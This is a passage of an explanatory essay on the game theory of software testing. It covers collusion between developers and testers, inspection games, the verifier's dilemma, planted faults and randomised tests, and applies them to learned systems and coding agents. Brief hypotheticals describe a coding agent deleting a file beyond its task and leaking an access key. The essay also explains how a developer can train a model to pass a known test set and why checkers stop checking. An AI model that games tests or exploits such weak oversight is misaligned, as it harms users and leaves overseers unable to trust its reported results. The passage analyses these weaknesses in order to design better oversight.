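The 50% rates depend on neither player being able to predict the other. If the tester always concentrated on files, the developer could neglect packages and pass every time. Tests that the developer can predict therefore weaken the incentive to do quality work, as do blind spots that the developer and tester share. Ruggeri and Soyer describe a related game by Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe (2013), who borrowed it from research on protecting airports. The tester is like a guard with too few patrols, and chooses test cases at random with the probabilities that give it the highest payoff. The developer plays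 the attacker. It gains nothing from the faults themselves but may get credit for delivering quickly.

### How large the reward must be

The general version of the game replaces the reward of 4 with the reward/effort ratio, R, which is the reward for a favourable verdict divided by the extra effort that quality work takes. Payoffs are in units of that extra effort. (This R is unrelated to the R for joint silence in the general prisoner's dilemma.)

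| | Tester: poor | Tester: quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: poor** | R/2, R/2 | 0, R − 1 |
| **Developer: quality** | R − 1, 0 | R/2 − 1, R/2 − 1 |

The developer gains (R − 1) − R/2 by choosing quality if the tester does poor work, and (R/2 − 1) − 0 if the tester does quality work. Both equal R/2 − 1, so quality is dominant when R is above 2 and poor work is dominant when R is below 2. When R is exactly 2, neither player gains or loses by switching, so all four cells are Nash equilibria.

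Since each player pays 1 for quality work, an R of 2 is a reward equal to their combined extra cost. The customer has to offer more than that, even though only one of them will collect it. Suppose that the reward is a bonus of $30,000 and that quality work costs each player an extra $20,000 in time and equipment. R is then 1.5, and the payoffs are:

| | Tester: poor | Tester: quality |
|---|---|---|
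| **Developer: poor** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0.5 |
| **Developer: quality** | 0.5, 0 | −0.25, −0.25 |

Poor work is now the dominant choice for both the developer and the tester, and the resulting equilibrium is the outcome they both like best. They therefore no longer face a prisoner's dilemma, but users still get a system with an obvious fault that the tester misses half the time.

This case is important for learned systems because high verification costs lower R. Suppose quality work means the $3 million of trials needed to support a failure rate of one in a million, and it costs the developer as much as the tester. The reward must then be more than $6 million. A customer who offers $1 million can expect poor work from both. That may still be the right amount of work if failures cost little, but the players have no reason to consider the cost of failures.

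### Taking turns, working harder and copying text

In practice a tester often starts only after the developer has finished. Ruggeri and Soyer work through Feijs's version of this game, in which the tester sees the quality of the developer's work before choosing how well to test. With the original payoffs, a tester who sees poor work gets 3 by testing well and 2 by testing badly. A tester who sees quality work gets 1 by testing well and 0 by testing badly. The tester therefore tests well in either case. The developer can foresee this, so it expects 0 from poor work and 1 from quality work and chooses quality.

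According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers call a prisoner's dilemma in which the players take turns the "farmer's dilemma", after a passage in Hume about neighbours who lose their harvests because neither trusts the other to return a favour. Here the favour would be a lenient test. A developer that hands over poor work and hopes for leniency has nothing left to offer by the time the tester decides. Taking turns doesn't help when the reward is as small as R = 1.5, because the tester then does poor work whatever the developer hands over, so the developer does poor work too.

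Feijs also allowed for intermediate levels of quality. Suppose that middling work costs half as much extra as quality work, that the player who does better work always wins and that equally good players each win half the time. With a reward of 4:

| | Tester: poor | Tester: middling | Tester: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer: poor** | 2, 2 | 0, 3.5 | 0, 3 |
| **Developer: middling** | 3.5, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | −0.5, 3 |
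| **Developer: quality** | 3, 0 | 3, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

Quality work is no longer dominant, because middling work takes less effort and is enough to beat a tester who does poor work. But quality work always has a higher payoff than poor work, so neither player should expect poor work from the other. Once they rule out poor work, quality work always has a higher payoff than middling work too. Both therefore do quality work, as in the game with two levels.

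When R is 1.5 and there are only two levels, both players do poor work. With three levels, a player whose opponent does poor work gets 0.75 from poor work but 1 from middling work, so joint poor work is no longer an equilibrium. The best reply to middling work is quality work, and the best reply to quality work is poor work, so the best replies form a cycle. In the mixed equilibrium, each player does poor, middling and quality work a third of the time. Small improvements can therefore get a developer and a tester out of joint poor work even when the reward is too small to justify a large one.

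In all these games the better worker is certain to win. Feijs drops that assumption in a game where one player copies a text and the other looks for errors. The reward is 5.

| | Tester: poor | Tester: quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: poor** | 2.05, 2.95 | 0.31, 3.69 |
| **Developer: quality** | 3, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

These payoffs correspond to a copyist who makes four errors when careless and one when careful, and a tester who catches each error with probability 0.2 when careless and 0.5 when careful. A careless copy gets past a careless tester with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the copyist expects 0.41 × 5 = 2.05 and the tester expects the other 2.95. If both are careful, the single error gets through half the time, and each expects 2.5 minus 1 for the effort of being careful, or 1.5.

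Careful work is again the dominant strategy for both the copyist and the tester, yet they would again prefer that both be careless. The customer would not, because if the copyist corrects every error the tester finds, the final text has 3.2 errors on average when both are careless and 0.5 when both are careful.

However, the tester needs a higher R than the copyist to have a reason to be careful. A careful copyist leaves only one error, and careful testing raises the chance of catching it from 0.2 to 0.5. Careful testing is therefore worth the effort only if 0.3R is more than 1, so R must be above 3.3. The copyist's care is worth the effort whenever R is above about 2.6. If R is 3, the copyist is careful, the tester is careless and an average of 0.8 errors remain. A developer's good work can therefore leave the tester without enough reason to test carefully, even when the customer would still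 want careful testing.

### Working together repeatedly

A developer and a tester who work together on many versions of a system could earn more by both doing poor work every time. They don't need to agree on this or even discuss it. Each could do poor work as long as the other does, and punish the other's first quality work by switching permanently to quality work.

Whether the threat is strong enough depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. It is lower if the players are impatient or might not work together again. Joint poor work gives each player R/2 in every round, which is worth (R/2)/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks the pattern gets R − 1 once and R/2 − 1 in every later round. Joint poor work can last if

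(R/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ (R − 1) + δ(R/2 − 1)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ 1 − 2/R.

This kind of tacit collusion requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.5 when R = 4 and at least 0.8 when R = 10. A larger reward makes the collusion harder to sustain because it increases what a player can gain by breaking the pattern once. But preventing collusion this way is expensive, since at δ = 0.9 the reward must be more than 20 times the cost of quality work.

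The formula also assumes that each player is sure the other will collude. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other will do quality work from the start, trying to collude is worthwhile only if δ is at least (R − 2)/(R − 1). This threshold is about 0.67 at R = 4 and 0.89 at R = 10.

Feijs cites the experiment that introduced the prisoner's dilemma, run by Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood in 1950, as evidence that people cooperate when they play repeatedly. Two people played the same game 100 times, and Feijs counts 60 rounds in which both cooperated and 14 in which both defected. Roth (1993) gives the details in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. The players could communicate only through their choices. Joint cooperation paid one player half a cent and the other a full cent, and joint defection paid them nothing and half a cent, respectively. They ended with 40 and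 65 cents. Those totals fit Feijs's count if the lower-paid player defected alone in 18 of the remaining 26 rounds and the other player in 8.

If both players had always defected, they would have earned nothing and 50 cents, while if both had always cooperated, they would have earned 50 cents and a dollar. Dresher and Flood concluded that people tend not to play equilibrium strategies and instead look for a way to split the difference. John Nash disagreed, arguing that 100 rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can respond to what the other has done. He said that the threat of permanent defection would be very nearly an equilibrium here, and a true one if the game had no fixed end. On that reading, two self-interested colleagues could settle into poor work even if neither cared about being fair to the other.

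One pair of players can't settle the matter, and other early experiments produced conflicting results. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed the disagreement mainly to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) provides much better evidence, pooling data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In the repeated games, a pair played until a random draw ended the game, and participants then started again with someone else, which let the researchers see how behaviour changed with experience.

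The survey reports estimated rates of cooperation for a game with the same relative payoffs as Feijs's game at R = 3, where the threshold for δ is one third. The table gives the percentage of people who cooperate in the first round, which in Feijs's game would mean doing poor work. The last column comes from putting the payoffs for R = 4 into the survey's fitted equation.

| Chance of another round | R = 3, first game | R = 3, fifteenth game | R = 4, fifteenth game |
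|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 49 | 20 | 11 |
| 50% | 55 | 50 | 36 |
| 89.5% | 62 | 81 | 69 |

Beginners cooperate about half the time and pay little attention to the chance of another round. With experience, they learn to cooperate when the game is likely to continue and to stop when it isn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette's earlier *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* also found that cooperation falls to low levels with experience when no equilibrium can support it. A new developer and tester may therefore be less likely to collude than an experienced pair who expect to work together for years. Even for the experienced pair, collusion isn't certain. If 81% of people try to cooperate in the first round and the two choices are independent, both members of a pair will try about 65% of the time.

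These results may exaggerate the danger of collusion. Cooperation in a laboratory usually harms nobody else, while a tester who does poor work knows that users may suffer, and many testers take pride in finding faults. The participants could also see exactly what their partners had done, whereas a developer that sees only verdicts can't be sure whether a FAIL came from diligent testing or luck. If both sides do poor work, the table of verdicts implies a one in 32 chance of five FAILs in a row, so a developer that retaliates after five will sometimes punish a tester who is still colluding. Collusion is therefore easier for colleagues who read each other's code and tests than for organisations that exchange only reports.

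A contract with a known end date should prevent collusion in theory. Neither the developer nor the tester has a reason to do poor work in the last round, because no one can retaliate afterwards. The threat of retaliation therefore has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games with a fixed end much as they play games without one, except in the final few rounds. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people learn to cooperate until some late round and then defect, and that they first defect earlier as they gain experience. A fixed contract may therefore give the customer only a few rounds of diligent testing at the end.

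Nash suggested instead rotating the experiment's players and withholding information about their choices until the end. Rotation is easy to apply to testing. If a manager chooses one of four testers at random for each version, the chance that the same pair will meet next time is only 25%. By the threshold formula, a reward of about 2.7 times the cost of quality work is then enough to prevent collusion within a pair, compared with 20 times when δ is 0.9. The four testers might still develop a shared habit of being lenient with developers, and each has to spend time learning a system that a permanent tester would already know.

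### Learned systems and disputed verdicts

Feijs's game requires a specification that neither player disputes. Without one, the tester can't write test cases before the system exists, and a PASS or FAIL doesn't settle who gets the reward. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy up a project and it deletes a file that looked unused. The tester calls this a failure, but the developer replies that tidying up means deleting unused files. Such arguments are probably common with learned systems, which rarely have a complete specification.

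The effect on effort is easy to calculate. Suppose that a share u of verdicts depends on who argues better, regardless of how well either player worked. Quality work can then change the result only in the remaining 1 − u of cases. It improves a player's expected reward by (1 − u)R/2 and still costs 1, so it pays only if

R > 2/(1 − u).

At R = 4, quality stops being worthwhile when more than half of verdicts depend on argument, and at R = 3, when more than a third do. Which side usually wins the arguments makes no difference, because the damage comes from making reward depend less on work. A vague specification may also let the tester earn its money more easily, by reporting trivial or debatable failures instead of searching for serious ones.

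Even when the verdict is clear, a flat payment for each FAIL ignores how serious the fault is. A tester paid this way has no reason to look for a fault that deletes a customer's database rather than one that misspells a file name. Common faults are usually easier to find, so the tester will look for those. Customers can respond by paying more for serious faults, as companies often do when they offer outside researchers bounties for security vulnerabilities. This works best when people can agree on how serious a fault is before it causes damage.

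Many testers earn nothing extra for a FAIL. They may work for a salary, or for a developer that prefers a PASS, and unequal rewards can change which choice is dominant. The equal and opposite rewards in Feijs's game therefore work better as a proposal for how to pay testers than as a description of how companies usually pay them.

Learned systems also make it harder to set a standard that rewards both sides for working well. In Feijs's game, a system passes half the time when both players do quality work. If it instead passes with probability z, the developer's effort is worthwhile only if zR is more than 1, and the tester's only if (1 − z)R is more than 1. At R = 4, z must be between 25% and 75% for both conditions to hold.

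If a single bad output counts as a FAIL, a skilled tester can make almost any language model fail, however carefully the developer trained it, so z is close to zero. The developer then does better by saving its effort and accepting the FAIL, while the tester collects the reward for finding faults that more careful work would have prevented. The customer can avoid this by setting a tolerable failure rate, such as three bad outputs in 3,000 sessions. But if the standard is so lenient that a careful developer passes more than 75% of the time, the tester will stop doing quality work because it rarely wins.

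## How often will a tester check when checking costs effort?

A tester whose pay depends on finding faults has little reason to examine careful work. In Feijs's game, even quality work contains a subtle fault for the tester to find. In the inspection game, the developer instead chooses between careful work, which leaves no fault, and careless work, which leaves one. The tester chooses whether to check at all, and neither sees the other's choice first.

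Careless work saves the developer c, but the developer loses F if the tester finds the fault. F could be a fine, a lost bonus or the cost of a delayed release. Checking takes the tester effort worth k. If there is a fault, a check finds it with probability d, and the tester earns B for finding it. The average payoffs below, with the developer's first, are relative to careful work that nobody checks.

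| | Tester: check | Tester: skip |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: careful** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |
| **Developer: careless** | c − dF, dB − k | c, 0 |

Suppose c = 10, F = 50, k = 5, B = 25 and d = 0.8. The average penalty for careless work that the tester checks is then 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the tester's average reward for checking it is 0.8 × 25 = 20.

| | Tester: check | Tester: skip |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: careful** | 0, −5 | 0, 0 |
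| **Developer: careless** | −30, 15 | 10, 0 |

If the developer is careful, the tester saves 5 by skipping the check. If the tester skips, the developer gains 10 by being careless. The tester then does better by checking, and once the tester checks, the developer does better by being careful, so no cell is a Nash equilibrium, as in Matching Pennies. This holds whenever dF is more than c and dB is more than k.

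In the mixed equilibrium, the tester checks with a probability p that leaves the developer indifferent. Careless work has an average payoff of c − pdF and careful work a payoff of 0, so

p = c/(dF) = 10/40 = 25%.

The developer is careless with a probability s that leaves the tester indifferent. A check has an average payoff of sdB − k and skipping has a payoff of 0, so

s = k/(dB) = 5/20 = 25%.

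The developer is therefore careless on 25 of every 100 versions. The tester checks about six of these and finds the fault in five, which the developer repairs. The other 20 go to users with a fault. Three quarters of the tester's checks are on careful work and find nothing, and the tester's rewards only just make up for the effort of checking.

Checking careful work may also have drawbacks beyond the effort. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the game in which one AI model answers questions and another, the auditor, decides whether to send each answer for closer examination. The auditor also incurs a penalty when it challenges a good answer. Suppose the tester loses another 5 in goodwill when a check finds nothing, because it delayed a sound release. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least 40% of versions are careless,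 so the equilibrium rate of carelessness rises from 25% to 40%.

### The paradox of penalties

Raising the penalty F does not make careless versions less common in equilibrium, because the rate of carelessness, k/(dB), does not depend on F. At first, a larger penalty makes the developer more careful. The tester then finds fewer faults and checks less often, until carelessness is as attractive to the developer as it was before. The table shows the equilibrium for different penalties, with everything else the same.

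| Penalty F | Careless versions | Checking rate | Versions released with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 15 | 25% | 83% | 8% |
| 50 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 100 | 25% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| 500 | 25% | 2.5% | 24.5% |

A penalty of 10 is too small to have any effect. Even if the tester checks every version, a careless developer saves 10 and loses only 8 on average. The penalty has to be more than c/d, or 12.5, to make the developer careful some of the time. Beyond that point, raising it only reduces checking, so users are safer with a penalty of 15 than with a penalty of 500.

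Raising the penalty from 15 to 50 reduces checking, which saves about 2.9 per version in checking costs but lets through about 12 more faulty versions in every 100. The saving is too small to justify this if each of those faults does more than 25 in harm. This threshold equals the tester's reward, B, because in equilibrium the tester's gain from a check equals its cost when each fault found is worth B. If finding a fault is worth more than B to everyone affected, extra checks would be worth more than they cost, but the tester has no reason to make them. The same problem arises when a developer has a low harm share.

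Doubling the tester's reward to 50 would halve carelessness to 12.5% and reduce the share of versions released with a fault to 10%. It would not change the checking rate, because that rate depends on the developer's payoffs. A manager who judged the reward by the number of checks would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

The paradox holds only if the tester's reward stays the same when the penalty rises. If the tester receives half of every penalty, raising the penalty F from 50 to 100 also raises the reward B from 25 to 50, and carelessness falls by half. But a tester who shares in the penalties has more reason to report faults that are debatable or don't exist.

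The tester must also be free to respond to the developer's behaviour, and have time to do so. A tester with a fixed monthly quota of checks won't cut back when the developer becomes more careful. Even a tester who can cut back may take months to notice the change. Until then, the tester still checks 25% of versions, so a careless developer would lose 20 on average from a penalty of 100 and has good reason to be careful. Managers who measure the effect during this period will see an improvement that may not last.

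The two rates may also never settle at their equilibrium values if players adjust their behaviour gradually, because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, the mixed equilibrium is not in general a stable attractor. Carelessness can lead to more checking, which leads to more care, then less checking, then carelessness again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards repeatedly while the models are in training. In an experiment where one model wrote code for programming problems and another checked it, they report up to 52% fewer hallucinations than with their best alternative. This suggests that repeatedly adjusting the rewards can help, but the experiment did not test whether larger penalties alone leave misconduct unchanged.

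### Committing to a checking rate

A tester can avoid the paradox by announcing its checking rate in advance and keeping to it. Suppose it promises to check 26% of versions and chooses them by public lottery. By being careless, a developer would now lose 0.26 × 40 = 10.4 on average and save only 10, so it is always careful. The tester makes only slightly more checks than before, but carelessness falls from 25% to zero.

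A larger penalty helps in this case. If F is 100, a promise to check 13% of versions is enough to keep the developer careful, which halves the effort spent on checking without exposing users to more faults. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a more general result for organisations that check claims, such as an agency that pays benefits to people with few assets. The agency commits to a probability of auditing each kind of claim, and applicants then decide whether to lie. A larger penalty or a cheaper audit can only help the agency, even if applicants always settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it.

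The example has no exact best rate. At 25%, the developer is indifferent and might be careless, while any rate above 25% could be slightly lower and still deter carelessness. Das and colleagues show that the same problem can arise in their model, so they calculate rates that come as close to the best result as the agency likes. Their model is more favourable to the auditor than software testing is, because an audit always exposes a false claim and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. A test can miss a fault, so no checking rate will deter carelessness if the penalty is less than 12.5.

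The main difficulty is keeping the tester to its promise to check. If the developer is always careful, every check costs the tester 5 and finds nothing. A tester who earns money only from faults would lose 1.3 per version by checking as promised, so it would rather skip the checks and hope that nobody notices. Its employer could instead pay 5 for each check, but would then need to know that the tester did the checks properly. The employer can use a log to confirm that a coding agent ran through 1,000 tasks overnight, but not that anyone read the results closely enough to notice that the agent had copied an access key into a public file.

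### The verifier's dilemma

Luu and colleagues named this problem the verifier's dilemma in 2015 research on blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep without a central authority. The computers' owners can earn money by adding entries, and each owner is supposed to check what the others add. Checking takes computing power and usually earns nothing, so an owner who expects the entries to be valid does better by not checking. In July 2015, the Bitcoin network temporarily split after some owners built on an invalid block of entries that they had not checked.

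*opML* (2024), a proposal for verifying machine-learning computations on a blockchain, models the dilemma as an inspection game. If the party that submits results cheats less often than a threshold, a rational validator never checks, and the cheating goes undetected. In the example above, this threshold is 25%. A tester who earned 25 per fault would therefore lose money by checking the work of a developer who was careless 20% of the time, even though that developer would be far from reliable.

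The reward needed to keep a tester looking rises quickly as faults become rarer. If a share φ of versions has a fault, a check pays for itself only if

B > k/(dφ).

With k = 5 and d = 0.8, B must exceed 25 if a quarter of versions have a fault, 625 if one in 100 does and 6,250 if one in 1,000 does. The share φ includes versions whose faults remain despite careful work, and such faults are common in learned systems. A tester may therefore stop checking a system that still has faults because it has too few to justify the effort.

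This can prevent a lot of worthwhile testing. In the earlier example of a coding agent with a possible $8 million fault, the first week of testing costs $40,000 and has a 5% chance of finding the fault. A tester who earns nothing unless it finds the fault therefore needs a reward of more than $800,000 to work that week. If three weeks of testing find nothing, the chance that the fault is there falls to about 1.4%, and the reward for a fourth week would have to be about $5.8 million. The fourth week is still worth its cost to everyone affected, but few developers would offer that much, and few testers could afford to work for several weeks with so little chance of being paid.

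A tester who would suffer from an undetected fault has an additional reason to look for it. In *opML*'s game, validators lose L if a false result goes unchallenged. With such a loss, the equilibrium rate of carelessness becomes k/[d(B + L)], so a loss of 25 has the same effect as doubling the tester's reward. A company that tests a coding agent before using it on its own database therefore has a stronger reason to check than an outside tester who will never use the agent.

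Larger penalties can lower the rate of cheating but not eliminate it, because nobody would put effort into checking if cheating never happened (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024, *It Takes Two*). *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related problem for a company that pays strangers to train a model. The verifier repeats randomly chosen stages of the training to see whether the results match. This takes only a small fraction of the computation used in training, but a verifier who expects to find nothing would still consider it a waste of money. The paper proves that without a further incentive, there is no pure equilibrium in which the trainer and the verifier are both honest.

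### Planting faults

Their remedy is a "capture-the-flag" protocol, in which the work contains planted deviations, or flags, so that the verifier has something to find and an incentive to find it. An employer could similarly put secret faults into some versions of a system, pay the tester to find them, and remove them all before release.

In the inspection game, each planted fault replaces one caused by careless work. If the employer plants a fault in 10% of versions and pays the usual 25 for finding it, the tester is still indifferent between checking and not checking when planted and real faults together average one for every four versions. The developer can therefore be careless only 15% of the time. If the employer plants a fault in 30% of versions, a check earns the tester 0.3 × 20 = 6 even if the developer is never careless, so the tester checks every version and the developer is always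 careful.

The employer doesn't need every version checked. It could instead send the tester a random 26% of versions and plant faults in 30% of those. This costs about 1.6 per version in rewards, while a tester who can be trusted to do the same checks for 5 each would cost 1.3 per version. To avoid having to trust the tester, the employer therefore pays about 0.3 more per version, plus the cost of planting and removing the faults.

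Planted faults can also attract testers who would otherwise work on something else, such as outside researchers who search for faults in bug bounty programmes. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) models a programme in which each researcher knows their own cost of searching and takes part only if the expected prizes exceed that cost. If several researchers find the same bug, one of them gets the prize at random.

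In one of their examples, there are two researchers, each with a cost that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A real bug exists half the time, and anyone who searches has an even chance of finding it if it does. Finding it is worth 2 to the company, which can promise at most 0.5 in prizes. The results are:

| | Real bug only | With an artificial bug |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which a researcher searches | 0.12 | 0.22 |
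| Chance that someone finds the real bug, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Company's expected gain after paying prizes | 0.088 | 0.111 |

The company can achieve the second result by offering about 0.34 for the real bug and 0.16 for an artificial bug that anyone who searches will find. (The prizes printed in the paper, about 0.29 and 0.21, attract slightly more searching than is best for the company.)

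A prize encourages more searching when it is promised for an artificial bug, because the real bug may not exist and is harder to find. One artificial bug is enough, since money promised for another that is harder to find would encourage less searching. But the benefit depends on how much the company can promise. In this example, a company that could promise at least 0.94 would do just as well by offering the whole amount for the real bug.

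The model also assumes that a researcher who takes part looks for every bug, but someone could find the easy artificial bug, collect the prize and leave. An employer who plants faults for a regular tester has the same problem, and should vary their number and difficulty so that the tester never knows whether any are left. An earlier paper, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan's *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes* (2023), considers inserting an artificial bug only with some probability, which would also leave searchers unsure whether there is one.

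Researchers also need to be able to trust the company about the artificial bug. A company that offers less for artificial bugs could falsely claim that it inserted a real bug itself, or it could promise an artificial bug and never insert one. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the company publish a coded commitment to the altered software before the search begins. The code doesn't reveal where the bug is, but the company can later release the altered software so that anyone can confirm that it matches. A zero-knowledge proof could show from the start that the bug exists without revealing its location, although such proofs are still hard to engineer for practical software. A notary could also keep a record of the bug.

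An employer can also use planted faults to estimate d. Suppose a tester finds eight of ten planted faults and four real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, d is about 0.8 and there were probably five real faults, one of which remains. If real faults are only half as easy to find, there were probably ten, and six remain.

When detection rates are low, checking may not be worth the effort even if faults are common. EE World describes LAVA, a 2016 technique that automatically adds hundreds of thousands of vulnerabilities to programs to test the tools that search for them. Many popular tools found only about 2%. At a detection rate of d = 0.02, a check in the inspection game would earn 0.5 on average even if the developer were careless every time. Checking takes 5 in effort, so a tester would never do it. Shared blind spots can also lower d, and halving it from 0.8 to 0.4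 doubles the rates of both carelessness and checking.

Planting faults has drawbacks for the people involved. Distrust proposes that software companies use a *random red team*, in which engineers take turns secretly planting vulnerabilities. Anyone who spotted a vulnerability would receive a bounty, and an engineer who got one past a colleague's review would receive a larger bounty. Distrust acknowledges that engineers would become suspicious of each other, spend less time on new features and perhaps save up vulnerabilities for their own turn. Two colleagues could also agree to let a vulnerability through and split the larger bounty. Distrust suggests firing anyone who does this, but the company would need to detect the collusion.

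Planting a fault can be harder in a learned system than in ordinary code, where a programmer can change a few lines and later change them back. A learned system may need retraining, which can change other behaviour too, so the tester might examine a system that differs in many ways from the one users will get. It is easier to mix known failures into the outputs a tester has to judge. Zhao, Chen and Zhou note that such "attention challenges" work on verifiers who are honest but lazy. The challenges show whether a tester is reading the outputs, but not whether the tester has thought of the situations in which the system is most likely to fail.

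### Randomising the tests

Even if a tester is diligent, a developer who knows what the tester will check can be careless about the rest. Software teams usually keep a collection of regression tests, which they rerun after each change to make sure existing features still work. As the collection grows, they may have time to run only some of the tests. Kukreja, Halfond and Tambe (2013) observe in *Randomizing regression tests using game theory* that developers often know which tests will run and may submit poorly tested code for parts of the program those tests don't cover.

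Their solution is the security game described earlier, with the tester as defender and the developer as attacker. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The developer may know how likely each test is to be drawn, but not which tests the tester will draw for the next version. Ruggeri and Soyer explain that these probabilities depend on each test case's value to each player.

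For example, suppose the coding agent has one part for files and another for packages, and the tester has time to test only one part of each version. The developer saves 10 by neglecting files and 5 by neglecting packages. As before, F is 50 and d is 0.8, so the developer loses 40 on average when the tester examines a neglected part. If the tester examines files in just over 25% of versions and packages in just over 12.5%, the developer loses more than it saves, on average, by neglecting either part. The tester can therefore protect both parts while testing fewer than four in ten versions.

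The tester should test a part more often if the developer can save more by neglecting it. When there isn't time to deter all neglect, the tester should also consider how much harm each fault would do. Suppose the agent has ten parts, and neglecting any one saves the developer 10. Deterring all neglect would take 2.5 tests per version. A tester who can run only one test per version must either leave some parts unprotected or obtain a larger penalty. With a penalty of just over 125, testing each part 10% of the time is enough. A larger penalty works here because the tester has committed to the schedule.

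Kukreja and colleagues presented their method as a new idea and illustrated it with an example application. They did not run a field trial, so their paper shows how to calculate a randomised schedule but not how much carelessness it would prevent. The calculation's inputs are also hard to estimate. If neglecting packages saves the developer 10 instead of 5, a schedule that tests packages 13% of the time won't deter the neglect.

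Random testing can also take a long time to find a fault that gets in anyway. If the tester examines packages 12.5% of the time and each examination has a 0.8 probability of finding the fault, the chance of finding it in any given version is 10%, so it lasts ten versions on average. A team may therefore want to run its most important tests on every version and choose only the rest at random.

The tester of a learned system has to keep the test prompts secret, as well as the schedule of checks. A developer who knows a fixed set of prompts can train the system to handle them without making it much safer on others. The tester can draw new prompts at random from a large private collection, but the developer will see some of them whenever it receives a report of what went wrong. The tester then has to keep writing replacements, so each check takes more effort.

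## What happens when developer and tester each count on the other?

In the inspection game, the tester earns money only when the developer has been careless. Often, though, both lose when a fault reaches users. The developer loses customers, and the tester loses its reputation or, if it uses the system itself, its own data. Each one's testing then protects the other, so each can save money by leaving the work to the other, which economists call free-riding.

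### Two chances to find the same fault

Suppose a coding agent has a fault, and the developer and the tester look for it independently. Either can find it with probability e at a cost of e²/2, so each extra point of probability costs more than the one before. If either finds the fault, the developer repairs it. If both miss it, each loses 0.4. When the developer's probability is e₁ and the tester's is e₂, the developer's expected cost is

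e₁²/2 + 0.4(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂).

A small increase in e₁ costs the developer e₁ per unit and saves it 0.4(1 − e₂). Its best choice is therefore e₁ = 0.4(1 − e₂), which falls as the tester works harder. The tester's best choice has the same form, so in equilibrium

e = 0.4(1 − e), which gives e = 0.4/1.4 ≈ 0.29.

Both miss the fault with probability 0.71², or about 0.51, so together they catch 49% of such faults.

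An escaped fault means a loss of 0.8 for the pair, but each party considers only its own 0.4. Their joint loss, including effort, is lowest when e = 0.8(1 − e), or about 0.44, at which level they catch 69% of faults. Each would be better off if both kept a promise to work at that level. But a party that believed the other's promise would do best to cut its own e to 0.22. The 69% catch rate is efficient only for the two of them, since the calculation leaves out any losses to users.

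### When another tester makes things worse

Without a tester, the developer in this example would find 40% of faults. When a tester joins, the developer cuts its own rate to 29%. Total detection still rises to 49%, but it would have reached 57% if the developer had kept working as hard as before.

If each party loses 0.8 instead of 0.4 when a fault escapes, adding a tester lowers total detection. The table shows the equilibrium percentages for different numbers of parties, all of whom lose the same amount if a fault escapes.

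| Parties looking | Loss 0.4: each finds | Loss 0.4: together | Loss 0.8: each finds | Loss 0.8: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 29 | 49 | 44 | 69 |
| 3 | 23 | 55 | 34 | 72 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 29 | 74 |

With the larger loss, it takes eight parties to find more faults than one would find alone.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, proves a general version of this result for a team whose members are all punished if an error gets past the team. Each new member leads everyone to make less effort. Adding a member raises total detection only if a 1% increase in a member's chance of missing an error lowers the marginal cost of effort by more than 1%. If the marginal cost falls steeply enough, people relax only slightly before further cuts in effort stop being worthwhile, and the extra checker more than makes up for the lost effort.

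With a cost of e²/2, this condition holds when e is below one half. A developer who finds 80% of faults alone is well above one half, which is why adding a second party lowers total detection so much. Adding a second party raises total detection only if each party's loss is less than about 0.62.

The same thing can happen when the tester doesn't free-ride. Suppose a regulator pays an outside tester who always finds 25% of faults, and an escaped fault costs the developer 0.8. The developer cuts its own detection rate from 80% to 60%, and total detection falls from 80% to 70%. Total detection returns to 80% only if the outside tester can find 75% of faults. The developer is better off even when total detection falls, because it saves more on testing than it loses from the extra faults. If an escaped fault costs the developer only 0.4, the same outside tester raises total detection from 40%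 to 47.5%. A weak outside tester is therefore most likely to lower total detection where the developer was already testing thoroughly, though the exact numbers depend on a cost curve that is hard to measure.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

So far, the developer and the tester have searched the same system independently. Other ways of dividing the work create different incentives. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian (2004) compares three cases, where reliability depends on the total effort, the lowest individual effort, or the highest.

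We can use the earlier formula for expected harm, A/n, to calculate how many tests each party would run. Suppose A is 1,000,000 times the cost of one test. The tester is a company that plans to run the agent on its own database and bears 64% of the harm, while the developer bears the other 36%. If nobody else were testing, the developer would run √360,000 = 600 tests and the tester would run √640,000 = 800.

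| What counts | Example | Equilibrium | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Both add new prompts to a shared pool of tests | Tester runs 800, developer none | 1,000 between them |
| Weakest link | Each tests a different part of the system | Any equal number up to 600 each | 707 each |
| Best shot | Both run the same list of tests | Tester runs 800 or developer runs 600, the other none | 1,000 by one of them |

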